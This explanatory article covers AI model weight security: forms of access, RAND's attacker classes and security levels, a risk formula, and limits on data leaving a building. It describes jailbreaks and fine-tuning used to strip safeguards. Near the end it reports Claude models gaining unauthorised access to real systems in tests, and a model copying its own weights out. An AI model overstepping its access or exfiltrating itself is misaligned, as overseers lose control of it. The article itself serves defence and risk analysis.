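# How model weight security and access controls limit which AI capabilities are safe

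## What are model weights, and who can reach them?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers set during its training, and they encode what the model can do. A leading language model has billions of them, stored in a file that anyone with a large enough computer can run. Many developers keep that file on their own servers and let customers send requests to it over the internet. This lets the developer refuse a request for help with a pathogen, record who made it and close the account. Once someone else has a copy of the file, the developer can do none of these things, and a person who means harm can use the copy without those safeguards. Whether a capability is safe to build or release therefore depends partly on who can reach the model and how.

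In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned and reported the accounts and used its findings to strengthen its safeguards. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that Anthropic could do this partly because Claude runs on a closed system that the company oversees. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS that a model is like a helper. Some companies control how you deal with the helper, while those that publish the weights offer one "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with".

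### From training to a product

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each weight sets the strength of one connection. In training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, and whenever the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights a little to reduce the error. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis written with guidance from over 100 experts, estimates that this first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

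The developer then fine-tunes the network, which means training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples. Fine-tuning can teach a model a specialty, such as reading radiological images, or train it to follow instructions or refuse dangerous ones. Running the finished model on a question is called inference, and it doesn't change the weights. Other companies' software usually reaches a model through an application programming interface (API). The software sends a question to the developer's machines and gets an answer back, while the weights stay on those machines.

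Safeguards keep users from a model's dangerous abilities. Refusal training is part of the weights. The other safeguards surround the model: classifiers (separate programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous content), monitoring of how people use the service, and checks on who may open an account. Bengio and colleagues make a related distinction between a model, such as GPT-5, and a system, such as ChatGPT, which adds an interface, content processing and web access. A thief who copies the weights gets the model but not the system. The copy includes the refusal training, but anyone who has the weights can train the model further and may undo it, so safeguards bind only the people who have to use the developer's interface.

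*Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022) traces the problem to software being both information and a tool. People can inspect, copy and share a model as a file, but its owner can also let them use it in limited ways without giving away its design. Rules about use hold only as long as the user cannot alter the model or build another one, so every other control depends on control over copying.

Releasing only part of the information rarely works as a compromise. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT produced offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users who found substitute code online could then use the model in full, while it was useless to everyone else. Shevlane lists ways to harden a copy that runs on the user's own hardware, such as encrypting the weights so that they work well only with a secret key, but he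 calls this approach an uphill struggle.

### Five forms of access

Bengio and colleagues describe a range of ways to share a model, from keeping it private, through a chat application or an API, to publishing the weights along with the data and code. This range covers only the access developers choose to offer. A list for judging danger also has to include the access people obtain that no developer meant to give them, and the access staff have that customers don't. The list below runs roughly from the least to the most powerful kind of access.

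| Form of access | What the person can do | Can the developer see it? | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Querying with safeguards | Get whatever the refusals and classifiers let through | Yes | Yes |
| Querying without safeguards | Draw on abilities that the product withholds | Yes, if it keeps and reads the records | Yes |
| Fine-tuning through the developer's service | Retrain a hosted copy on chosen examples | Yes, both the examples and the later use | Yes |
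| Holding the weights | Run, alter, copy and pass on the model | No | No |
| Insider access | Depends on the job; at most, everything above, plus code and unreleased models | In part, through internal logs | Only until a copy leaves |

Auditors call ordinary querying black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines it as designing inputs, submitting them to the system and analysing the outputs. With this kind of access, the developer can cap the number of requests, change the rules, remove an ability that turns out to be harmful, or offer different abilities to different kinds of user, which is known as tiered access. In the early days of GPT-3, OpenAI sorted uses into those it considered generally safe, those it banned and those it would judge case by case. A developer can also close an account, but it cannot take back answers the user has already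 received.

Developers sometimes deliberately give outside testers a "helpful-only" version of a model, which does not refuse requests, and switch off the classifiers so that the testers can find out how much harm the model could do at worst. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that a malicious tester could use such a version for help with a cyberattack. Other people get some of the same access by jailbreaking, which means writing prompts that get past the safeguards. In both cases the model still runs on the developer's machines, so the developer can record the exchange and cut the person off, but may not notice a well-disguised request in time.

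Fine-tuning through the developer's service gives users more influence over the model but no copy of it. Shevlane suggests that the developer vet each proposed change on safety and ethical grounds. Vetting matters because users can get round the safeguards through the service itself. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Zhan and colleagues used a closed model's fine-tuning API to remove protections that the developer had trained in. Ranking fine-tuning against unguarded querying in the table is a judgement, because a user with a fine-tuned model may still face classifiers, while a tester with a helpful-only model may have no way to teach it anything new.

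Someone who holds a model's weights can query the model, switch off any surrounding systems and fine-tune it at will. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of AI auditing, calls access to the weights "strictly stronger" than access to the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible outputs, because anyone with the weights can calculate those probabilities. Access to the probabilities is stronger than the ability to query the model alone. The paper compares black-box access to crash-testing a car, whereas an auditor with the weights can also inspect every component.

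Users can have deep access to a model without possessing its weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* describes "de facto white-box" access, in which users can run any process they like on a model but cannot copy its weights. Such arrangements still need care. Charnock and colleagues note that a tester who sees output probabilities may be able to work out details of the model's size and internal design.

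Insiders are employees, contractors and others with legitimate access who misuse it. Some have less power over a model than someone who stole the weights would, since their jobs may never give them access to the weights. Others can access the weights, the training code and models that nobody outside the company has seen. An employer can log what staff open and revoke their logins, but neither step helps once a copy has left the company.

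*The Indian Express* article *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites five people familiar with OpenAI's practices, who said that anyone there who could open the company's code could also see the technical details behind many of its projects. In October 2026 federal agents arrested an engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The accusation is unproven, and the article describes access to conversations and internal documents but doesn't mention weights. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders and that its recent actions show the programme is working.

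### Why protect the weights first?

RAND (2024), a non-profit American research organisation, devoted a long report to one of an AI company's many secrets, its model weights, after interviewing 32 people from national security, the security industry, AI companies and elsewhere. RAND first argues that the weights are the end product of everything expensive in AI development: the chips, the training data and the improvements in method. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Those models are now old, and Bengio and colleagues put the price of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who steals the weights gets the finished model without having to assemble the chips, data and methods behind it.

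Using a model's weights costs far less than training them. RAND named only two other things that a thief would need. One is the model's architecture, the structure designed before training, which a thief might infer from the weights. The other is computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words, about four to every three words). At that rate, the $78 million that reportedly went into training GPT-4 would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The estimate assumes hardware big enough to hold a model whose weights take up terabytes.

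A leak is also permanent. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly; the press reports it cites concern Meta and the French company Mistral. Hosting sites can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues think is a real obstacle for casual users, but a motivated person can find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. A developer can fix a flaw in a model it hosts itself for everyone at once, whereas people with their own copies may never install the update. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, as a matter of shared international interest because the risks from released weights cross borders and cannot be reversed.

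RAND's remaining reason is that weights are easier to protect than most of the alternatives. The file is huge, so unauthorised copying is easier to notice or prevent, and most people who work with a model don't need to read the whole file and can use an interface that resists copying. An architecture is small enough for an engineer to remember, and much training data comes from public sources. A later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), found that the know-how that makes AI systems better is also hard to protect, because it is scattered across code, documents, experiments and people, and a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it.

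Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, said in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that he probably spent almost half of his time thinking about "protecting that one file", which contains the company's model weights.

This argument is a good reason to protect the weights first, but it doesn't justify protecting only the weights. Part of it concerns what is feasible to guard, which is a poor measure of how much damage the loss of other secrets would do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that leaked know-how could in some cases lower the barriers to dangerous capabilities. RAND also left the misuse of legitimate APIs outside its scope, and people can misuse an API without stealing anything.

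### Having a capability and making it available

A capability is something a model can do, together with how well it can do it. Most safeguards restrict access to a capability without changing the capability itself. A model that declines every question about nerve agents may still have learned a good deal about them. Charnock and colleagues observe that the guardrails on a released product can hide the full extent of what the underlying model can do, so a tester who has only the product may mistake a refusal for an inability.

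The harm a model could add depends on its uplift, which is how much more able a person or group is to cause a given harm with the model than without it. Researchers measure uplift by comparing people who have the model with people who have only some baseline, such as the internet. In an invented example, if 5 in 100 volunteers can plan a dangerous procedure with a search engine and 20 in 100 can do it with a model as well, the uplift is 15 percentage points. If the volunteers had used a version with working safeguards, the uplift might have been close to zero. A model's uplift therefore depends on who is using it and through which form of access, so low uplift for customers is very weak evidence of low uplift for someone who steals the weights.

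Developers and lawmakers try to act on such measurements by setting capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability at which a company's policy or a law calls for stronger protection. Bengio and colleagues describe the usual form as an if-then commitment, in which the developer promises to take specific measures if a model reaches a given level.

The safe capability ceiling is the highest capability at which the expected harm stays tolerable, given how well the model is secured and who may use it. Estimating that harm means weighing what people could do with each form of access by the chance that they get it. "Tolerable" is a value judgement, so two governments with the same evidence could place the ceiling differently. A threshold is a level set in a document, and it may be in the wrong place. The ceiling changes with the circumstances, even if the written threshold stays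 the same. For example, a model could be below the ceiling while only a few vetted researchers can query it on a server, but above it once an employee steals the weights.

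## How do theft and access decide which capabilities are safe?

Two chances set the safe capability ceiling. One is the chance that somebody gets unguarded access to a model, which means using it with its safeguards removed, bypassed or never applied. A thief with a copy of the weights has unguarded access, and so does a customer with a working jailbreak. The other is the chance that this person then causes a catastrophe that they could not have caused without the model. Multiplying the two gives the risk from one class of actor by one route, and adding up all the classes and routes gives the total:

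yearly risk at capability c = Σ p(a, r) × h(a, c)

The symbol Σ means adding up over every combination of actor class a and route r. The term p(a, r) is the chance that actors of class a have unguarded access by route r during the year, and h(a, c) is the chance that they then cause a catastrophe with a model of capability c. Someone has to choose a tolerance, the highest yearly risk they will accept. The ceiling is the highest capability at which the total stays within that tolerance.

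Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar structure but no arithmetic. For a model that could help people make biological weapons, it recommends that the developer argue that neither using the product nor stealing the weights would make the relevant actors significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that the tolerance is 0.1% a year, or one catastrophe in a thousand years on average, and that anyone who gets unguarded access to a certain model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe with it. If the chance of theft is 30% a year, the annual risk is 30% of 2%, or 0.6%, which is six times the tolerance. If better security cuts the chance of theft to 3%, the risk falls to 0.06%, which is within the tolerance. The model is then below the ceiling, although its capabilities haven't changed.

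Now suppose the developer builds a more capable model, which gives anyone with unguarded access a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. With the same security, the risk is back at 0.6%, and the chance of theft has to fall to 0.5% to bring the risk down to the tolerance. In general, the highest acceptable chance of access is the tolerance divided by the chance of catastrophe given access, so if a model is ten times as dangerous, the chance of access must be ten times lower.

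The examples so far assume that attackers can get at a model's capabilities only by stealing it. If there is also a 10% chance that somebody bypasses the first model's safeguards through the ordinary product, that adds 0.2% a year to the risk. This is twice the tolerance, so the model is over the ceiling even if nobody can steal it.

| Harm given access | Chance of theft | Chance of bypass | Yearly risk | Within 0.1%? |
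|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30% | 0% | 0.6% | No |
| 2% | 3% | 0% | 0.06% | Yes |
| 20% | 3% | 0% | 0.6% | No |
| 20% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.1% | Just |
| 2% | 0% | 10% | 0.2% | No |
| 2% | 3% | 10% | 0.26% | No |
| 2% | 3% | 2% | 0.1% | Just |

The example understates the risk from theft in one way. Thieves can keep their copies, so p has to include the chance that someone still holds a copy stolen in an earlier year. If the chance of a new theft is 3% every year, the chance that somebody holds a copy by the end of the second year is nearly 6%, and the yearly risk reaches about 0.12%. A model that was acceptable in its first year is therefore over the ceiling in its second, unless defences have improved.

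A developer has more time to deal with a bypass. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, built a more detailed version of the calculation for one route, in which novices with less than $30,000 seek dangerous help from a hosted assistant. They multiply the number of attempts a year by the damage per success and the average chance of success, which depends on how long people keep trying. Safeguards lower that chance by making success take longer. If someone would need ten weeks with an unguarded model, and getting round refusals adds six, they succeed only after sixteen weeks, and many people will have given up by then.

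Clymer and colleagues then simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets the model to answer any question. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a developer who repaired the safeguards or restricted access within one month would have acted in time. However, a developer cannot restrict access to a stolen copy. Their argument also assumes that no outsider is likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove the safeguards, so a developer using it would still need to add the risk of theft.

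### The least protected route

Because the risks add up, the total can depend mostly on the easiest way in. In the example, halving a 3% chance of theft lowers the total risk by 0.03 percentage points, while halving a 10% chance of bypass lowers it by 0.1.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a poorly protected way to access a model. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that should have blocked help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on Claude. Roughly 50,000 people had this access. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic said many of the vendors had no screening that could stop even the less sophisticated weapons-makers it worries about. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so nobody was reviewing the conversations.

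The contractors didn't need to steal anything, so stronger protection for the weights would not have helped. Anthropic later had a Claude model search the transcripts. Of those it flagged, 62 came from neither the company's own teams nor deliberate safety tests. Staff read all 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. That doesn't show that the route was safe, and Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that other, similar gaps exist. It also corrected its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February 2026 from "very low" to "low".

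Some of the people who might try to steal model weights also use the ordinary service. Anthropic (2026) reported in September that suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and commercial spyware vendors had misused its models. These cases are poor evidence of how often anyone tries to steal weights, because a developer can detect misuse of its own service much more easily than a careful intrusion.

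### Who can steal, and who gains?

An attacker adds much to the total risk only if they can get access to a model and do much more harm with it than without it. For biological weapons, the people a model would help most are often bad at stealing model weights.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates what would happen if AI could coach people in both laboratory work and planning an attack. It covers individuals and groups of up to five, partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, so AI could make the most difference to them. The share of people with a doctorate in laboratory biology who could synthesise a virus would rise from about 20% to 40%. Among people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, it would rise from about 1% to 11%. The number of people who could engineer a virus and avoid being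 stopped would rise from 89,000 to 981,000.

Few of those people could break into a leading AI company, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses this point in setting its security requirements. RAND sorts attackers into five classes, from amateurs to the most capable states. Google judges that the people who would gain most help with such weapons are unlikely to be a substantial theft threat, even at the level of the third class. For a lone novice, theft adds little to the sum and jailbreaking adds much more, so the safeguards on the product are the more urgent defence.

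States have the best chance of stealing a model, but a state with a weapons programme already employs specialists who know much of what the model could teach. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that states may still get more absolute uplift than less capable actors, despite getting less relative uplift, because they can combine a modest improvement with trained staff, private data and advanced laboratories. To take invented figures, a novice whose chance of success rises from 0.01% to 0.1% is ten times as likely to succeed but has gained less than a tenth of a percentage point. A state that goes from 20% to 30% is only 1.5 times as likely to succeed but has gained ten points, and the formula requires this absolute gain.

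The risk also depends on how likely the actor is to want to cause a catastrophe, and states usually look less dangerous in this respect. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that publishing the weights of a model that can help with weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than losing them to a rival superpower, because terrorists and other non-state actors are far more likely to create biological weapons.

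All this offers some comfort about theft by states, but only if the weights stay with the thief. *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short list of motives that Banerjee says was written hastily, suggests that a state might sell a stolen model to other countries, perhaps for more than $100 million, and that activists might publish one for ideological reasons. Banerjee thinks a state is unlikely to publish a stolen model, since being found out would harm its diplomatic relations. Even so, a small chance of a leak matters. If, to use figures that are also invented, a state has a 10% chance of stealing a model and one theft in ten ends with the weights on the open internet, then novices have a 1% chance of getting a copy that none of them could have stolen. In the second model of the worked example, that alone would be twice the acceptable chance of access.

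The classes of actor also overlap before the theft. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) reports that states seek access to American AI technology by recruiting insiders and getting their own people hired for remote jobs under stolen identities. An estimate could miss theft by an employee who works for a state if it rates theft by states as unlikely because the network is hard to hack, and theft by insiders as unlikely because few employees hold a grudge.

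### When the model can do AI research

Attackers who are able to steal a model are most clearly likely to gain a great deal when that model greatly speeds up AI research. Banerjee gives the example of a developer whose unreleased model makes its research five times as fast. A state that is behind in AI development could steal the model, use it to speed up work on its own next model in the same way, and might overtake the countries ahead of it. By contrast, Banerjee sees little value in stealing a model that customers can already use, particularly if openly published models are only a few months behind.

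Google reasons that unrestricted access to a model that accelerates research could help an attacker build even more powerful models and gain other dangerous abilities. The harm from access therefore includes whatever a thief can do with the stolen model's successors. If the model could fully automate a research team's work, a thief with enough computing power might build those successors quickly, before anyone had defences against them. Anthropic's policy also explicitly covers users backed by top-tier states at this level of capability.

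The weights alone may give a thief less than this. Google expects the acceleration to come from models combined with the company's tools and ways of working, which the thief would have to rebuild. Banerjee notes that the weights reveal the architecture but few of the methods behind it, though anyone who managed to steal the weights has probably taken many of the methods too. The thief would also need many chips, both to run copies of the model as researchers and to train whatever those copies designed. These points lower the estimate for a model that only helps with research, but they are less persuasive for one that can do all of it, since it could presumably help rebuild the missing tools.

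It is also harder to say what counts as a catastrophe. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, from the newsletter multipliercg, lists two feared results of theft by a state. The state could build a superintelligence and lose control of it, or it could use the stolen model to make a totalitarian government permanent. Most people would call either a catastrophe, but whether it is catastrophic for a rival merely to catch up depends on who the rival is and who is judging.

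### How far can the formula be trusted?

A model can be excellent at finding flaws in software and poor at virology, so Google sets separate capability levels for each kind of danger. One can still calculate total harm by estimating the harm from each danger and adding the results, but the highest safe capability is then a set of combinations rather than a single level. Abilities also interact. The experts whom Righetti interviewed compared the obstacles to bioterrorism to layers of Swiss cheese, where removing two layers can do more than twice the damage of removing one. A developer who checks each ability separately could therefore pass a model whose combined abilities exceed the safe limit.

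The probabilities are a more serious problem, because nobody knows them well. Righetti's central estimate is that coaching in laboratory work and planning, without safeguards, would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or tiny group from 0.15% to about 1%. The 90% range for the second figure is 0.15% to 13%. A developer who used the top of that range would need to make access more than eighty times as rare as a developer who used the bottom. Six experts and five skilled forecasters who reviewed the work gave a lower central estimate of 0.6%, also with a wide range.

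For cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides the risk into the number of actors, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack. AI raised the estimated risk in seven of its nine scenarios, and all four factors contributed. The paper advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

Better tests of capability would narrow only part of this uncertainty, since uplift in a laboratory does not translate directly into catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* surveyed forecasters about a randomised trial of whether AI helps people with laboratory work. The forecasters thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a large human-caused outbreak would only double. The tests are also getting harder to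 interpret. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had already found that Anthropic did not adequately support its February argument that the risk from automated research was very low.

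Estimates this rough can't show that a model with a calculated risk of 0.09% is safe and one with 0.11% is not, but they are more useful for comparing routes. If one route is ten times as likely to give access as another and leads to the same harm, the developer should fix it first, however severe that harm is. Rough estimates can also be enough to reject a model, because if even a low estimate for one route exceeds the limit, the developer doesn't need to estimate the others. Finding a model acceptable is much harder, because it requires a believable upper estimate for every route, including any that the developer has overlooked, as Anthropic had overlooked its contractor platforms.

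A model can also cause harm through its own conduct, without a thief or malicious user. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The testers had deliberately left off the models' cyber safeguards, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment let the models reach the internet. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The formula needs an extra term for this kind of harm, and weight security does little to reduce most of it. In the worked example, a model with a 3% chance of theft has a risk of 0.06%. If its own conduct adds 0.05 percentage points, the total is 0.11%, which is over the ceiling. Weight security does help reduce the risk that a model copies its own weights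 out of the developer's systems.

Wider access can also reduce harm. People who defend computer networks can use a capable model to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them, so wider access may raise p while lowering h. Suppose that giving the first model to vetted defenders raises the chance of a leak from 3% to 4%, but their repairs halve the harm given access, from 2% to 1%. The risk then falls from 0.06% to 0.04%. Google makes a related argument about cyber abilities. It expects automated defence and social adaptation to limit the damage from a stolen model, and concludes that the costs of higher security are probably not justified. This depends on defenders acting quickly enough, because finding a flaw early does little for a hospital that takes a year to install the repair.

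Defenders have fewer quick fixes in biology, and Google itself cites the difficulty of building defences against some of these weapons. But measures outside the AI company can still reduce the harm that someone with access to a model could do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3% as things stood and 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. The second estimate fell to 0.4% if governments also kept leading models' weights closed, developers guarded against jailbreaks, and companies that sell synthetic DNA had to screen their customers and orders. The first two measures reduce access, while the third makes a weapon harder to build even for someone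 who has the model. The experts judged the three measures together, so the figures can't be used to separate out the effect of keeping the weights closed.

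## What does it take to stop each kind of thief?

The worked example assumed a chance of theft. The real chance depends on who is trying to steal the weights and how well the developer protects them. People usually discuss both in terms from RAND's 2024 report, which sorts attacking operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and describes five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the class with the same number.

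### Five classes of attacker

The classes rank operations by their resources, such as money, skill, staff, infrastructure and existing access to the target. Each class can do everything the classes below it can.

| Class | Name | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers who attack everyone at once and hope that something works |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | Individual professional hackers; capable groups making untargeted or low-priority attacks |
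| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups, well-funded terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies doing routine work |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The handful of operations that matter most to the most capable states |

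The table classifies operations rather than organisations, so one intelligence agency can run both OC4 and OC5 operations. The leading countries can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares an OC5 operation to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and using access their state has built up over decades. A developer faces such an attack only if a state ranks the developer's model among its few highest priorities, which becomes more likely as models become more valuable.

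OC3 is the most mixed class. RAND grouped employees with criminal gangs because defending against either takes about the same investment, although the measures needed only partly overlap.

### What can each class do?

RAND listed 38 ways to attack a company that holds model weights and grouped them into nine categories. Four categories are ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing passwords and other credentials, breaking the system that controls access, and finding a way round it. The other five are attacks specific to AI, eavesdropping on equipment or reaching isolated networks, physical break-ins, tampering with suppliers, and recruiting or pressuring staff. RAND usually included an attack only if there was evidence that someone had carried it out in the real world. It also included some new attacks that most of the experts who commented thought likely, and a few that several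 experts knew of from non-public cases.

The 32 people interviewed, including 14 who worked at leading AI companies and six government security specialists, helped score how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance that a single operation succeeds, 2 means 20% to 40%, and so on up to 5 for more than 80%. The scores are for attacks on an average technology company with basic, widely available security.

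Bribery, for example, scored 1 for OC1 and OC2, 4 for OC3 and OC4, and 5 for OC5. Getting an agent hired by the company scored 1 for the first three classes, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. In eight of the 38 attacks, including this one, only states have much chance of success. A company that has prepared thoroughly for criminals may have no defence against any of them.

The scores are rough. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the attacks, and some gave ranges or descriptions instead of numbers, so RAND had to judge what the central view was. The experts largely agreed about hacking and weaker attackers, but disagreed much more about states and about attacks that involve buildings, suppliers or people. These are the cases where a developer most needs a reliable estimate.

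The scores are more likely to be too low than too high. Most intrusions by states and other persistent attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts said the public never learns of the vast majority of the best-resourced state operations. The scores also apply only to theft by a foreign state working in secret. A developer has a much harder problem if its own government is willing to raid domestic companies.

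Each score covers a single operation, so the chance that at least one of several operations succeeds is higher than the score for any one of them. If ten groups each make one attempt a year with a 5% chance of success, there is a 40% chance that at least one gets in that year.

### Five levels of protection

RAND defined each security level by the attackers it should stop, then asked the experts which measures a company would need at a minimum. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

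| Level | What it adds | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Encrypted weights, login checks that need more than a password, access logs, standard commercial security products | None specified |
| SL2 | Weights kept only on servers, tracking of every copy, outside testers who try to break in, a response team on call at all hours | None specified |
| SL3 | A few central stores, interfaces that resist copying, approval by several people, staff screening and a programme against insiders | 2 |
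| SL4 | Physically separate machines, confidential computing, hardware limits on output, a security team of about 100 | 4 |
| SL5 | A completely isolated network, armed guards, nobody allowed to work on the system alone, hardware with mathematically verified designs | 8 |

SL2 mostly means applying ordinary good practice everywhere. It doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. From SL3 onwards, the company has to assume that attackers have some access or ability it doesn't know about. At SL4, it can no longer trust ordinary software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, because a state may know of many unreported flaws, so the most important protections have to be built into specialised hardware.

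This assumption explains the growing number of layers. A layer counts as independent if the experts believe it would hold even after every other layer had failed. If a state has a 50% chance of getting through any one layer, it has a 25% chance of getting through two, about 6% for four and 0.4% for eight. These figures are invented, and they hold only if the layers really are independent. If a bribed administrator can switch off five of the eight layers, only three remain.

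Extra protection in one place doesn't make up for a gap in another. A company could do everything else well and still have its model stolen because somebody left a second copy on a less secure server.

RAND offers its lists of measures as guidance rather than as a certification standard, so a company could adopt every measure for SL3 and still be unable to stop a criminal gang. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage from Google's safety policy that commits to the goals and principles of the levels but not to the measures, which makes the commitment harder for an outsider to check.

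### The main defences

The first step is to keep few copies of the weights and store them in a small number of controlled places. RAND treats this as a precondition for most other protections, because a developer can't watch or restrict access to copies that researchers have scattered across its network. At SL3, at most 20 people can copy the weights, and each full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive.

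Few people need to read the weights directly, so SL3 bars even authorised staff from doing so and gives them one of three alternatives. The first is a set of approved functions, such as sending the model text and getting an answer back. The security team has to check that nobody can misuse these functions, including ones that look harmless. If a function returns a single weight, for example, someone could run it a trillion times to copy the whole model. The second alternative lets researchers run any code on a server that sends out very little data. The third is a sealed room, where they can work freely on an isolated computer but can't bring storage devices in or out.

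Requiring more than one person to approve a change makes a single bribed, threatened or careless employee less dangerous. At SL3, two people have to approve any change to sensitive code. SL4 adds a delay of at least a day, so that an attacker who has taken over several employees' computers can't propose and approve a change while the staff are asleep.

Isolation limits the routes into and out of the machines that hold the weights. SL4 allows a few connections, each through simple hardware built for that purpose. At SL5, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection, except when the developer deploys the model. For deployment, RAND proposed storing the weights in tamper-proof devices that can run the model but can't output its weights. Similar devices guard the internet's most sensitive encryption keys, but in 2024 RAND knew of nobody who had built one for AI.

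Encryption normally protects data only while it is stored or moving. A chip has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an attacker who controls the computer could read them then. Confidential computing protects the weights during this step by using a secure area inside the chip. The key to the weights never leaves that area, which runs only code that the developer has checked and signed. The code decrypts the weights, runs the model and sends out only the answer.

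The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was a strategic next step towards protecting weights, but the technology was not ready for everyday use in 2024. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in 2026. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, part of the protection depended on the computer's main processor, and commercial designs were not meant to withstand physical attacks. An attacker might also be able to leak data by combining permitted operations that are each harmless on their own.

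### How long does it take to copy a model?

The size of the weights helps the defender. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. If the building's outbound links carry a combined 10 megabits a second, copying the file takes 800,000 seconds, or about 9 days. At 1 megabit a second, it takes about 93 days.

For SL4, RAND suggests a much stricter limit. All connections together should send out no more than about 5% of the size of the weights in a year, which for this model is about 13 kilobits a second. The hardware has to enforce the limit, for example with cables that can't carry more, so that an attacker who controls every computer inside still can't raise it.

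A thief may not need all of a terabyte-sized weight file. The file shrinks by half if each weight is cut from 8 bits to 4, and the model still works reasonably well. Some models might also have a part that is dangerous on its own. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the file's size.

| Limit on all outgoing data | Full terabyte | 4-bit copy (500 gigabytes) | One tenth (100 gigabytes) |
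|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | 5 days | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 46 days | 9 days |
| 13 kilobits a second | 20 years | 10 years | 2 years |

The limit of 93 days falls to 9 in the last column, which is much less reassuring. The defence is also much weaker for small models. A model with 20 billion weights at 4 bits each takes up 10 gigabytes, which a link of 1 megabit a second can carry in less than a day. RAND warns that limiting the output may stop being workable if models that small become dangerous.

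The experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought they would be extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought they would fail and badly disrupt legitimate use. They may have disagreed because the limits affect small and large deployments differently. If a token takes up about four bytes, 13 kilobits a second is about 400 tokens a second, which might be enough for a small research team but not for millions of customers. The developer could run more copies, each behind its own limit, but a thief could then send stolen data out over several links at once.

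In their 2026 standard, Thiergart and colleagues make a physical limit on how much data can leave the building the last line of defence, because it still works if every other measure fails and nobody notices the theft. They haven't yet set a figure for the limit, and they point out that it depends on the model being much larger than the outputs that have to leave.

### Could anyone reach SL5?

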